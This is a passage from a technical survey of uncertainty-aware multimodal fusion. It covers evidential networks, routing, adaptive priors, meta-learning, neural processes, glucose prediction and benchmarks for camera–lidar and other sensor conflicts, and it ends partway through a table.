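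Trust discounting offers partial protection because it caps the evidence that any modality can keep, but the protection is weakest for the modalities that the system trusts most. With a trust of 0.9 in the camera and 0.3 in the lidar, the tenfold increase raises the fused belief in "cyclist" only from 0.066 to 0.074. With a trust of 0.9 in both, the same increase turns the tie into a belief of 0.61 in "cyclist" and 0.32 in "pedestrian".

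### Unified routing

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to use a separate network, called a router, to set the weights based on information from every modality. Their system has one evidential network for each modality and another that receives the features of all the modalities. The router outputs weights that add up to one, and the fused evidence is the weighted sum of the evidence from all the evidential networks.

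Unlike Lu and colleagues' trust networks, the router can compare modalities. Suppose the camera and lidar produce the same pair of contradictory opinions at night and by day, but the lidar is right at night and the camera is right by day. A rule that uses only the opinions must assign the same weights both times. Zhang and colleagues prove, under a convexity assumption about the loss, that any such rule has an unavoidable extra loss, which grows with the variation in the best weights among cases with identical opinions. A router that also uses the darkness of the image could do better, though the proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

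The loss combines four terms:

- the expected cross-entropy of the fused opinion
- the average expected cross-entropy of the individual evidential networks, with a weight of 0.3
- a penalty for relying too heavily on a few networks across a batch of cases
- a penalty for similar hidden features in different modalities' networks

The third term is zero until the sum of the squared average weights exceeds a limit. With three networks and a limit of 0.5, for example, average weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) incur no penalty because their squares add up to 0.46, while weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) incur one because their squares add up to 0.66. This lets the router give more weight to a strong modality while still using the others.

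The router multiplies the raw evidence by its weights without first putting the evidence on a common scale, so equal weights for the camera and the rescaled lidar would again give 0.90 for "cyclist". To cancel the tenfold difference, the router would have to learn weights of about 0.91 for the camera and 0.09 for the lidar. It can learn these weights because all the networks train together, but it would need retraining if an engineer later replaced the lidar network with one that used another scale.

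The table compares accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Best other method" is the most accurate of the fifteen methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with theirs.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Xu and colleagues' averaging | Best other method | Unified routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Scene | 75.8 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| LandUse | 61.0 | 65.9 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
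| NUS | 44.7 | 44.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Caltech-6V | 93.7 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| PIE | 91.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| WebKB | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 88.3 |

Routing also lowered the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It averaged 18.2 per cent over eight datasets, against 26.5 per cent for the best competing method. The error is still large, and on PIE it was 52.5 per cent. Nearly all the predictions on PIE were correct, so the average confidence there must have been only about 45 per cent.

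Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple rescaling would do as well as the router by replacing it with three other rules while keeping the same evidential networks. The first rule weighted each network by its raw uncertainty, the second calibrated the uncertainties on validation data before weighting, and the third normalised the amounts of evidence. On six datasets, routing was on average 0.91 points more accurate than the best of these. The router is therefore useful, but it can't account for most of the 19.5-point lead over Dempster's rule on LandUse. The network that takes all the modalities together as input is a likely source of the rest.

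They also found that the networks' average weights had a correlation of 0.78 with their overall accuracy, but in single cases the correlation between a network's weight and whether it was correct was only 0.18. The router had apparently learned which networks are better in general much more than which one to rely on in a given case, so in practice it may behave rather like a set of fixed weights.

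In a further test, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each modality's input features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. Routing had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons. On LandUse, however, its accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent in the main test to 64.0 and 65.2 per cent under two sets of factors. Dempster's rule fell less, from 61.0 per cent to 52.8 and 56.9 per cent, but was still less accurate than routing.

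### Making fusion independent of scale

Another remedy is scale-invariant fusion, which is designed so that multiplying one modality's evidence by a constant has no effect. *Beyond Magnitude*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, takes this approach.

The scale of a modality's evidence carries information as well as bias. Dividing the evidence in each case by its total would turn both (0, 27, 0) and (0, 270, 0) into (0, 1, 0). It would do the same to a faint lidar return in fog with evidence of (0, 0.1, 0), and the system could no longer recognise that return as weak. Dividing by the modality's average evidence over many validation cases avoids this. If the average is 270, the clear reading of (0, 270, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0) and the faint one stays far below it. The correction then depends on the validation cases, so an average computed from daylight cases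 may be wrong at night.

### An adaptive prior for rare classes

The scale of the evidence can also differ between classes within one modality. If the training data contains many pedestrians and few cyclists, a network may produce a lot of evidence for pedestrians and little for cyclists, even when it classifies both correctly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior*, observed this kind of bias in breast cancer data. For cases of the Her2 subtype, one modality often gave strong evidence for the Normal subtype and another for the Basal subtype. Normal and Basal both had more training examples than Her2.

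Fusion can amplify the problem. Suppose the lidar network correctly identifies a cyclist but outputs evidence of only (0, 3, 0) because its training data contained few cyclists, while the camera network wrongly outputs (27, 0, 0). Any rule that gives more weight to larger amounts of evidence will choose "pedestrian".

The proposed correction changes the "+ 1" in αₖ = eₖ + 1. Each class gets its own prior βₖ, which depends on how well the network is doing on that class during training:

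αₖ = eₖ + βₖ

βₖ = γ × (training cases in class k) / (correctly classified cases in class k)

The setting γ controls the overall strength. If γ = 1 and the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of pedestrians, 50 per cent of cyclists and 90 per cent of cars, the priors are about 1.05, 2 and 1.11. For an ambiguous case with evidence of (4, 3, 0), the standard prior gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.50 and "cyclist" 0.40, while the adaptive prior gives both about 0.45. With strong evidence of (27, 0, 0), the probability of "pedestrian" falls only from 0.93 to 0.90. As the accuracy for every class approaches 100 per cent, the priors become equal.

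This prior is high for the classes that the network often gets wrong, which tend to be the rare ones, whereas a true base rate would be low for them. The correction suits an application in which missing a cyclist is especially serious, but the resulting probabilities may overstate how often cyclists appear.

The method has two other parts that affect the amount of evidence. It adds the variance of the average evidence across classes to the loss, so that all classes receive similar amounts, and it penalises differences between the modalities' estimated variances. The first part is debatable, because some classes are harder to recognise and a good network should assign less evidence to them.

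Chen, Xu and colleagues made the training sets unbalanced and tested on equal numbers of examples from each class. The table gives percentage accuracy for all classes and for the one-third of classes with the fewest training examples.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule, all | Dempster's rule, rare | Averaging, all | Averaging, rare | Adaptive prior, all | Adaptive prior, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
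| HandWritten | 84.2 | 69.3 | 79.4 | 63.4 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| Animal | 64.8 | 42.7 | 65.5 | 44.1 | 76.2 | 58.4 |
| Scene15 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 20.9 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| YaleB | 68.0 | 35.7 | 76.6 | 62.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Caltech101 | 73.9 | 53.6 | 74.7 | 56.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 |

The gains are much larger than those from learned trust or routing, especially for rare classes, and the method also had the lowest calibration error over all classes on every dataset. However, the balanced test sets favour a method that boosts rare classes, so accuracy would probably improve less on data with the same imbalance as the training set.

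The prior and the variance term each account for about five percentage points of the gain on Caltech101. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent without any of the three parts, 79.1 with the prior alone, 84.3 with the prior and the variance term, and 87.1 with all three.

None of this puts different modalities on a common scale. The method averages the modalities' evidence, weighting each in proportion to one minus its vacuity. The camera and the lidar with tenfold evidence get weights of 0.48 and 0.52. With the standard prior, the probability of "cyclist" is 0.91, slightly higher than with a plain average.

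## Estimating reliability from few labelled examples

Trust networks, routers and adaptive priors all learn from large labelled datasets. An engineer who fits a new type of lidar to the vehicle may have only a handful of labelled readings from it, and a hospital has little data on a new patient. A network trained on so few examples can classify all of them correctly and still give strong evidence for the wrong class on the next case. Meta-learning is meant to avoid this by training a network on many small tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

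### Support sets, query sets and MAML

An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. These examples form the support set, from which the network learns the task. The query set contains other examples of the same classes and is used to test how well the network has learned. In a 5-way 5-shot task, for example, the support set might hold five pictures each of trams, scooters, horses, buses and wheelchairs. Meta-training uses the labels of both sets. After training, the network has only the support labels for a new task.

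MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, produces a set of initial parameters from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new task. Its training has two loops:

1. The inner loop copies the shared parameters θ and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the support set. Each step subtracts a × (gradient of the support loss), where a is the step size.
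2. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted copy on the query set, and changes the original θ to reduce that loss.

The outer loop has to account for how the starting point affects the adapted copy. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss on both sets is ½(θ − 4)², and θ starts at 0. With a step size of a = 0.5, one inner step moves the copy to 2, where the slope of the query loss is −2. But raising the starting value by 1 raises the adapted value by only 0.5, so the slope with respect to the starting value is −1. The factor of 0.5 is 1 minus the product of a and the second derivative of the support loss, which is 1 here. In a large network, the second derivatives form a very large matrix, and every inner step adds another such factor, so the outer loop takes a lot of computation.

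### Choosing which queries to label

Meta-training also requires labels for thousands of query sets. Pandey and Yu (2022), in *Multidimensional Belief Quantification for Label-Efficient Meta-Learning*, use an evidential network to choose the sets that are most worth labelling. Their method, Units-ML, changes MAML's procedure as follows:

1. Draw a task with one labelled support set and several unlabelled query sets.
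2. Adapt the network to the support set.
3. Calculate the vacuity and the dissonance for every query, and average each over its query set.
4. Score each query set as λ × vacuity + (1 − λ) × dissonance.
5. Obtain labels for the set with the highest score, and use it in the outer loop.

The weight λ falls from 0.99 to 0.5 during training. Suppose one query set has an average vacuity of 0.6 and a dissonance of 0.1, and another has a vacuity of 0.2 and a dissonance of 0.6. At the start, the first set scores 0.595 and the second 0.204, so the method picks the set for which the network lacks evidence. By the end, the scores are 0.35 and 0.40, and it picks the set on which the network confuses the classes.

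The query sets share a support set, so the network adapts only once, and each rejected query set requires only one pass through the network. A simpler version of the method draws complete tasks and discards most of them, which wastes the adaptation and the support labels of every discarded task.

Vacuity is unreliable at the start of training. On CifarFS, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Pandey and Yu found low vacuity and high belief in wrong classes during the first epochs, which they attribute to overfitting. λ also gives vacuity nearly all the weight in these epochs, so in their main experiments they start selecting tasks only after five epochs.

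Both loops add a penalty to the log loss, equal to the belief in wrong classes multiplied by a weight η. If the camera network outputs (27, 0, 0) for a cyclist, this penalty is 0.9η, compared with 4.11 for the usual KL penalty. The belief penalty never exceeds η, whereas the KL penalty keeps growing with the evidence. Pandey and Yu raise η over the first ten epochs to a final value between 0.5 and 8, depending on the dataset. The network made confident mistakes with little or no penalty, but when the penalty was too strong, it gave high vacuity on every task and failed to learn.

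### A lower bound on belief in wrong classes

Belief in wrong classes would be a useful score for choosing tasks, but calculating it requires labels. Pandey and Yu prove that this belief is always at least half the dissonance, which can be calculated without labels.

To prove this, let B be the total belief, leave out classes with no belief, and number the rest so that b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ b₃ ≥ ⋯. The true class has a belief of at most b₁, so the belief in wrong classes is at least B − b₁. We still need to show that the dissonance is at most 2(B − b₁).

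If only one class has belief, the dissonance is zero and the result holds. Otherwise, the dissonance is a sum over pairs of classes. For a pair with bᵢ ≥ bⱼ, the balance is 2bⱼ/(bᵢ + bⱼ), and the pair contributes

[2bᵢbⱼ²/(bᵢ + bⱼ)] × [1/(B − bᵢ) + 1/(B − bⱼ)]

Let R be the belief in all the classes outside the pair, so that B − bᵢ = bⱼ + R and B − bⱼ = bᵢ + R. The second bracket then equals

(bᵢ + bⱼ + 2R) / [(bᵢ + R)(bⱼ + R)]

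Since 2bⱼ ≤ bᵢ + bⱼ, it follows that bⱼ(bᵢ + bⱼ + 2R) ≤ (bᵢ + bⱼ)(bⱼ + R). The pair therefore contributes at most 2bⱼ × bᵢ/(B − bⱼ).

For any class j, the beliefs in the classes numbered before it sum to at most B − bⱼ, so the pairs that j forms with those classes contribute at most 2bⱼ in total. Class 1 has no classes before it, so adding over the other classes gives a dissonance of at most 2(b₂ + b₃ + …) = 2(B − b₁). Averaging over the queries extends this bound to a whole task.

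At the crossing, averaging the camera's and lidar's contradictory evidence gives (13.5, 13.5, 0), with a dissonance of 0.9. At least 0.45 of the belief must therefore be in a wrong class. The amount is 0.45 if the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and 0.9 if it is a car.

The bound holds for any set of belief masses, however accurate the network is, because at most one class can be correct. The proof also contains a tighter bound, B − b₁, which is just as easy to calculate without labels. The two bounds are equal when only two classes have nonzero belief. When five classes share the belief equally and the vacuity is 0.05, B − b₁ is 0.76 and half the dissonance is 0.475.

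Neither bound detects a confident mistake by a single network. If the lidar network outputs (0, 27, 0) for a pedestrian, 0.9 of its belief is wrong, but its dissonance and both bounds are zero. This gap is serious because Pandey and Yu introduce belief in wrong classes to measure such mistakes. A second modality can partly fill the gap. Averaging in the camera's contradictory evidence raises the bound from zero to 0.45.

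On CifarFS, the average dissonance stayed close to the average belief in wrong classes throughout training. Pandey and Yu present this as confirmation of the theorem, which is already proven. The closeness is still informative because the theorem's inequality also allows the dissonance to be zero.

### Accuracy on few-shot image tasks

The table gives the percentage accuracies that Pandey and Yu reported in 2022 for 5-way tasks with a small convolutional network. Mini-ImageNet contains photographs in 100 categories. VERSA is a few-shot method that estimates uncertainty by sampling. The last two rows count only queries with vacuity below the threshold.

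| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CifarFS, 1-shot | CifarFS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.70 | 63.15 | 58.9 | 71.5 |
| VERSA | 53.40 | 67.37 | 60.6 | 74.69 |
| Units-ML without task selection | 51.38 | 66.75 | 59.80 | 76.15 |
| Units-ML | 50.86 | 68.16 | 59.84 | 76.69 |
| Units-ML, vacuity below 0.2 | 61.25 | 80.70 | 76.62 | 83.54 |
| Units-ML, vacuity below 0.1 | 82.26 | 91.07 | 87.92 | 90.46 |

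Task selection made little difference with ample training data. It helped more when Pandey and Yu limited training to 10,000 tasks, but not consistently. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 43.2 to 47.3 per cent after 4,000 tasks, made no difference after 8,000, and raised accuracy from 49.5 to 54.2 per cent after 10,000. On CifarFS, it raised accuracy by about two points after 4,000 and 8,000 tasks, but the gain had disappeared by 10,000.

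MAML reached only 35.7 per cent on mini-ImageNet with the same limit, so most of Units-ML's lead over MAML does not come from choosing tasks. Pandey and Yu also changed the loss and learned a separate step size for each layer and inner step.

The vacuity thresholds had a much larger effect. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.16 per cent over all queries to 80.70 per cent on those with vacuity below 0.2 and 91.07 per cent on those below 0.1. Pandey and Yu do not report what share of the queries each threshold keeps, but the kept queries cannot include more correct answers than the full set, so the shares are at most 84 per cent (68.16/80.70) and 75 per cent (68.16/91.07). If the network classifies the rejected queries at least as well as guessing, which is 20 per cent accurate with five classes, these limits fall to 79 and 68 per cent. The true shares may be much lower, since the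 average vacuity across the queries was 0.29, above both thresholds.

For 5-shot CifarFS, Pandey and Yu report that Units-ML had an accuracy of 83.3 per cent on the 70 per cent of queries where its confidence was highest, and 87.2 per cent on the most confident half. Comparing these figures with the table suggests that a threshold of 0.2 keeps roughly 70 per cent of the queries and a threshold of 0.1 keeps fewer than half.

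VERSA reached 78.3 per cent accuracy with 70 per cent of the queries kept and 84.3 per cent with half kept. Units-ML was 4.9 and 2.9 points more accurate at these shares, but it also led by 1.8 points over all queries. Its uncertainty therefore ranks the queries somewhat better than VERSA's does, though by less than the larger leads suggest.

Pandey and Yu tested unfamiliar inputs by adapting the network to mini-ImageNet support sets and then giving it pictures of birds from another dataset. The average vacuity was 0.48, compared with 0.29 for familiar queries. Vacuity was higher for the unfamiliar inputs, as it should be, but the network still assigned about half of its belief to classes that were all wrong. A fusion rule would give such an opinion considerable weight.

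All these tests used only images, so the dissonance measures conflict between classes, not between modalities. A multimodal version would need a support set with labelled examples from every sensor, and would have to learn from it both how to classify and which sensor to trust.

### Evidential neural processes

A network can also adapt to a new task without gradient steps. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) introduced networks that learn a distribution over functions and update it from a few observations. The closely related conditional neural process takes a context set of known input–output pairs, which serves as the support set. It encodes each pair, averages the encodings, and passes the average to a decoder together with a new input. The decoder outputs a mean and a variance for the corresponding output.

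That single variance does not separate noise in the data from a lack of context. Pandey and Yu (2022), in *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes*, therefore made the decoder output γ, ν, α and β, the four parameters of evidential regression. Their loss keeps the two terms of ordinary evidential regression and uses ν + α + 1/β as the evidence in the penalty for errors. It adds a third term, ν × D, where D is the distance from the new input to the nearest point in the context set.

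This third term pushes ν down for inputs far from the context set, which raises epistemic uncertainty. With α = 3 and β = 8, lowering ν from 2 to 0.2 raises the epistemic variance from 2 to 20, while the aleatoric variance stays at 4.

This partly resolves the ambiguity in ordinary evidential regression, where the data determines the total variance but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The division now depends on a distance the designer chooses. Straight-line distance suits positions on an axis or in a pixel grid, but two photographs of the same pedestrian can be far apart. A smaller problem is that 1/β, in the penalty for errors, depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies β by 10,000 and makes 1/β negligible.

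Pandey and Yu trained the network on sine waves of varying height and phase, with five known points for each curve. Its mean squared error was 0.039, compared with 0.046 for the ordinary version, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The gains were similarly small on image completion, where the network predicts a picture from 50 known pixels.

The networks differed more clearly in their uncertainty estimates. Both made large errors outside the range of inputs used in training, but only the evidential one had high epistemic uncertainty there. Its aleatoric uncertainty rose with the amount of noise Pandey and Yu added to the context points. When they chose which pixels to reveal next by always taking those with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the network completed the picture much better than with randomly chosen pixels. Because training ties this uncertainty to distance,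 picking pixels far from the known ones might work nearly as well.

The evidential version was also more robust to outliers in the training tasks. Pandey and Yu prove this advantage, which comes from the heavy tails of the Student t distribution. They acknowledge that an ordinary neural process with the same output distribution could also have it.

### Neural processes with several modalities

These tests had only one input. *Beyond Unimodal* (Jung, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presented a neural process for several modalities. It addresses the same problem of giving less weight to uncertain inputs, but without evidential learning.

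Ordinary classification has no context set for each new case, so the method keeps a small memory of training examples for every modality and class. During training, it replaces the example that the network uses least with one that the network finds hard to classify. For a new case, each modality compares its input with the examples in its memory and computes a mean and a variance for each hidden feature. Fusion weights each mean by the inverse of its variance and adds a prior, also calculated from the memory. As in Palo and colleagues' system, disagreement between the modalities does not directly raise the fused variance.

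An input's similarity to each example stored in the memory falls towards zero with distance. If an input is far from every stored example, the method therefore weights them all equally, and the input's features become an average over all the classes. This keeps the method from making a confident prediction for an unfamiliar input.

Jung and colleagues added noise at ten strengths to half of the modalities and averaged the results. The table compares their method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of Han and colleagues' evidential method, which uses Dempster's rule, and that of ordinary classifiers whose predictions are averaged across modalities.

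| Dataset | Dempster's rule, clean | Dempster's rule, noisy | Averaged classifiers, clean | Averaged classifiers, noisy | Neural process, clean | Neural process, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 98.1 | 82.4 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| CUB | 91.2 | 74.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| PIE | 91.2 | 62.2 | 87.2 | 67.7 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| Caltech101 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 81.9 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
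| Scene15 | 67.7 | 42.5 | 67.1 | 50.1 | 77.9 | 74.1 |
| HMDB | 65.2 | 36.6 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 72.0 | 64.1 |

The evidential method did worse than simple averaging on every dataset under noise. Dempster's rule ignores a modality that has no evidence, but this helps only if the network's evidence falls when its input is noisy. The large losses suggest that it often did not. Comparing inputs with stored examples seems to detect noise more reliably.

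This advantage may not extend to unaligned modalities, which the tests did not include. A clear lidar reading of a cyclist behind the pedestrian would closely match the cyclists in the memory and so keep its weight.

Jung and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of each dataset, so these were not few-shot tests either. An engineer could in principle fill the memory with a few labelled readings from a new lidar, but the encoders would also have to work on that sensor's readings.

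In this literature, "multimodal" can also describe an output distribution with several peaks, as in *Neural Mixture Density Processes* (Ding, 2026). The usual Gaussian output of a neural process cannot represent such a distribution. A model that is multimodal in this sense may have only one input.

### Predicting blood glucose for a new patient

Blood glucose prediction combines evidential learning, meta-learning and several sources of data. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes, and a prediction for the next half-hour or hour can warn them of a dangerous level. Patients respond differently to food and insulin, so a model should adapt to each one, but a new patient has little recorded data.

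*Personalized blood glucose prediction for Type 1 diabetes using evidential deep learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats each patient as one task in MAML. The network takes a window of recent data and outputs the four parameters of evidential regression, which give a predicted glucose level and its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On a dataset of 12 patients, its root mean square error was 18.6 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes ahead and 31.1 mg/dL for 60 minutes, lower than that of every other method in the comparison.

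Zhu's (2022) doctoral thesis lists the inputs as glucose readings, carbohydrates in meals and the insulin doses taken with them, then extends the method to data from a sensor wristband. *Enhancing self-management in type 1 diabetes with wearables and deep learning*, by Zhu and five co-authors, tests this extension on 12 patients. With one day of a patient's data for adaptation, the meta-learned model had an error of 39.4 mg/dL at 60 minutes, compared with 43.1 for ordinary transfer learning, in which a network trained on other patients continues training on the new one. With more personal data, the meta-learned model's error was 35.3 mg/dL.

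These results support meta-learning as a way to adapt from little data, but they measure only the accuracy of the predicted glucose levels. They do not show whether predictions with low stated uncertainty were more accurate.

The original glucose network also produces no separate opinion for each source, so a designer cannot calculate how much the sources conflict. It joins the glucose, meal and insulin records into a single time series and produces one output distribution. If a patient forgets to record a meal, the glucose readings will rise while the meal record shows nothing, and the network can respond sensibly only if it has learned from similar cases.

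Missing readings raise a related problem. Zhu fills short gaps in the glucose signal by drawing a straight line through the neighbouring values. The selected inputs do not mark which values are estimates, so the network cannot raise its uncertainty directly in response to a missing reading.

Researchers have continued to work on both parts of the method. *Personalized blood glucose prediction in type 1 diabetes* (2025) applies meta-learning and calls for evaluations that report the full range of performance. This matters for a warning system because a good average error can hide poor predictions for one patient. *Uncertainty-aware Blood Glucose Prediction from Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data* (Tan, 2026) studies evidential output layers alongside Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running a network several times with different units switched off.

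## Testing whether the reported reliability is right

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a system's reported reliability is right, or whether it stays right when the camera and lidar disagree. Ordinary recordings contain few such disagreements, so most papers create them artificially, and the results depend heavily on how they are created.

### A test protocol

A sound test has five steps:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Keep all recordings from one drive or one patient in the same set, because neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other.
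2. Set aside aligned cases in the validation and test sets.
3. Make conflicting versions of some of these cases, using replacement readings from the same set, and record which modality changed.
4. Choose every threshold and setting on the validation set.
5. Run the test set once. Report several measures for the aligned cases, for the conflicting cases, and for a mixture of the two in realistic proportions.

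Suppose an engineer is willing to withhold 10 per cent of decisions on aligned cases. She sets the threshold at the vacuity that 10 per cent of aligned validation cases exceed, then applies it unchanged to the test set. If 18 per cent of aligned test cases exceed the threshold, the network's evidence has shifted between the two sets, and the same could happen on the road. Choosing a new threshold on the test set would hide this shift.

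### Four ways to obtain conflicting cases

A tester can alter the inputs to imitate two of the causes of conflict that Xu and colleagues name, noise and misalignment. The table compares the main options.

| Source of conflict | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to one modality | Whether evidence falls as quality falls | Confident disagreement |
| One modality swapped with another class's | Whether the system detects two clear readings of different objects | Gradual faults |
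| Partial corruption, such as a patch from another image | How the scores change with severity | A clear boundary between aligned and conflicting cases |
| Naturally occurring conflict | How the system behaves in use | Rare faults, and often the cause of the disagreement |

A swapped case keeps the label of its unaltered modalities, which is a problem when there are only two. Suppose the tester swaps one at random and both networks read their inputs perfectly. If the camera then indicates a pedestrian and the lidar a cyclist, nothing in the readings shows which one the tester replaced. A fusion rule can be right in only about half of these cases, so low accuracy is mostly due to the test. A good system should report a reliability of about 0.5 for them.

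Using recordings that conflict naturally avoids this artificiality but requires more labels, because annotators would have to label the camera image without seeing the lidar reading, and the lidar reading without seeing the image. Such recordings are also rare. If 1 per cent of 10,000 recordings conflict, the tester has 100 cases, and an observed error rate of 40 per cent among them has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

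### LUMA

Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *LUMA*, criticise the field's usual datasets for taking several modalities from a single source, and its usual tests for adding Gaussian noise that bears little resemblance to real faults. Their own dataset, LUMA, has 50 classes and three modalities with separate origins:

- The images are small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, together with some artificial ones.
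- The recordings are of people saying the name of the class, from audiobooks, spoken Wikipedia articles and volunteers.
- The texts come from a language model, Gemma-7B, which responded to 13 prompts, such as a request to explain the word to a five-year-old.

Each version of the dataset has 500 training and 100 test cases for each of 42 classes. The other eight classes supply 3,859 unfamiliar cases.

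A software package lets the tester control the noise in each modality, the share of wrong labels, the number of unfamiliar cases and the diversity of the data. The noise includes fog and blur in the images, background sounds in the recordings and spelling mistakes in the texts. To reduce diversity, the package selects more examples near the centre of their class, with a probability proportional to 1/distanceᵏ. Bezirganyan and colleagues used k = 20, which makes an example about a million times less likely to enter the dataset than one half as far from the centre.

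These controls do not include a modality swap, but a tester could easily add one, because LUMA matches its images, recordings and texts only by class. For example, the tester could pair a photograph of a wolf with the spoken word "whale". This matching also makes the modalities independent, which favours Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion. LUMA therefore cannot reproduce cases where one obstacle, such as a parked van, blocks both sensors.

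The modalities also differ greatly in difficulty. With dropout networks, accuracy was 33.5 per cent for images, 86.7 per cent for recordings and 96.5 per cent for texts. The texts are easy partly because Bezirganyan and colleagues hid the class name in each one, asked Gemma to guess it, and kept the texts for which it guessed correctly. A swapped image would probably cause little measurable conflict, since a weak network should draw little evidence from it.

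The table gives the first results for three multimodal systems. The last column shows how well each system's epistemic uncertainty separated unfamiliar classes from familiar ones.

| Method | Accuracy, clean data, % | Change with noisy inputs, points | Change with less diverse data, points | AUROC, unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.1 | −6.3 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 99.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 | 0.50 |
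| Xu and colleagues' averaging | 97.3 | −14.8 | −12.8 | 0.91 |

The evidential system was much better at detecting unfamiliar classes, but it was the least accurate and lost the most accuracy on damaged data. The other two systems detected unfamiliar classes at chance level, but this may partly reflect how they were scored. Bezirganyan and colleagues used the entropy of a separately estimated epistemic component. The entropy of the averaged prediction is more common for an ensemble and might have done better. Bezirganyan and colleagues also describe all three systems as starting points that they did not try to optimise.

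### The Conflict benchmark

*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-part benchmark in which some inputs are replaced by inputs from other classes. The first part pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. In training, 70 per cent of the images of 1, 5 and 8 are replaced by images of other digits, and 70 per cent of the recordings of 0, 6 and 7 by recordings of other digits. The second part does the same with colour and depth images of ten types of room. In testing, the share of swapped cases in the affected classes ranges from 0 to 100 per cent.

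Their fusion method uses a probabilistic circuit to combine ordinary class probabilities from each modality's network, without evidence or Dirichlet distributions. The circuit is a network of weighted sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution, and it can remove any one variable exactly. Another network takes all the modalities as input and sets the weights of the sums for each case, so the circuit can give more weight to the camera by day and the lidar at night.

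The circuit also gives each modality a credibility score. The method calculates the fused prediction with and without that modality, and takes the KL divergence between the two. Suppose the fused probabilities of "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are (0.9, 0.1). Without the camera they are (0.3, 0.7), and without the lidar they are (0.95, 0.05). The divergences are 0.79 for the camera and 0.02 for the lidar, so after rescaling the camera has a credibility of 0.97 and the lidar 0.03. These scores measure each modality's influence on the prediction, so the camera would still have a credibility of 0.97 if the object were a cyclist.

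The table gives accuracies in per cent when all parts of each system train together. "Fixed" methods use the same circuit weights for every case. Under full conflict, every test case in the six affected classes has a swapped modality.

| Method | Digits, no conflict | Digits, full conflict | Rooms, no conflict | Rooms, full conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by credibility, fixed | 98.7 | 70.1 | 55.2 | 54.0 |
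| Average weighted by credibility, context-specific | 98.6 | 97.4 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| Circuit, fixed | 99.0 | 70.1 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| Circuit, context-specific | 99.2 | 99.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 |

A system that always relied on the recording would also score the fixed methods' 70 per cent on digits, because it would be right on the four unaffected digits and the three with swapped images. Tenali and colleagues also measured how often the clean modality had higher credibility than the swapped one. The fixed weighted average often gave the image lower credibility even when the recording was the swapped one, while the context-specific version identified the clean modality more often.

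The near-perfect results of the context-specific methods are less impressive than they look, because these methods also received a corruption mask, an extra input that marks the altered modality. With the mask, simply using the other modality would solve the digit task. The mask also reveals part of the label, because the digit must be 1, 5 or 8 whenever the image is marked. This may be why the context-specific circuit became slightly more accurate as conflict increased.

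The digit task would be much harder without the mask. An image of a 0 paired with the spoken word "five" could be a five with a swapped image or a zero with a swapped recording. If the replacements come evenly from the seven permitted digits, no rule based only on two clear readings can score above about 87 per cent under full conflict.

In one test, Tenali and colleagues replaced the true masks with ones that a small network predicted from the inputs. On rooms under full conflict, the context-specific circuit's lead over the fixed one shrank from 7.3 points to 2.0. The room test set has 654 cases, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are synthetic and tied to the class, and that real sensor failures may be more random.

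### Three questions about one score

Papers often use a single result to answer three different questions about an uncertainty score:

- Does it detect conflict? The measure is AUROC with conflicting cases as the positives.
- Does it predict error? The measures are AUROC with wrong predictions as the positives, and accuracy plotted against the share of cases kept.
- Does it match error frequencies? The measure is calibration error.

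Bezirganyan and colleagues addressed the first question by testing discounted fusion on swapped modalities, and Lu and colleagues addressed the second using AUROC. A method can do well on one question and poorly on another.

Suppose a test set has 900 aligned cases and 100 conflicting ones, and the system gets 5 per cent of the aligned cases and 40 per cent of the conflicting cases wrong. A conflict detector flags 80 per cent of the conflicting cases and 10 per cent of the aligned ones, and the system withholds its decision on every flagged case. The table assumes that flagged and unflagged cases within each group have the same error rate.

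| Group | Cases | Errors | Cases withheld | Errors among cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
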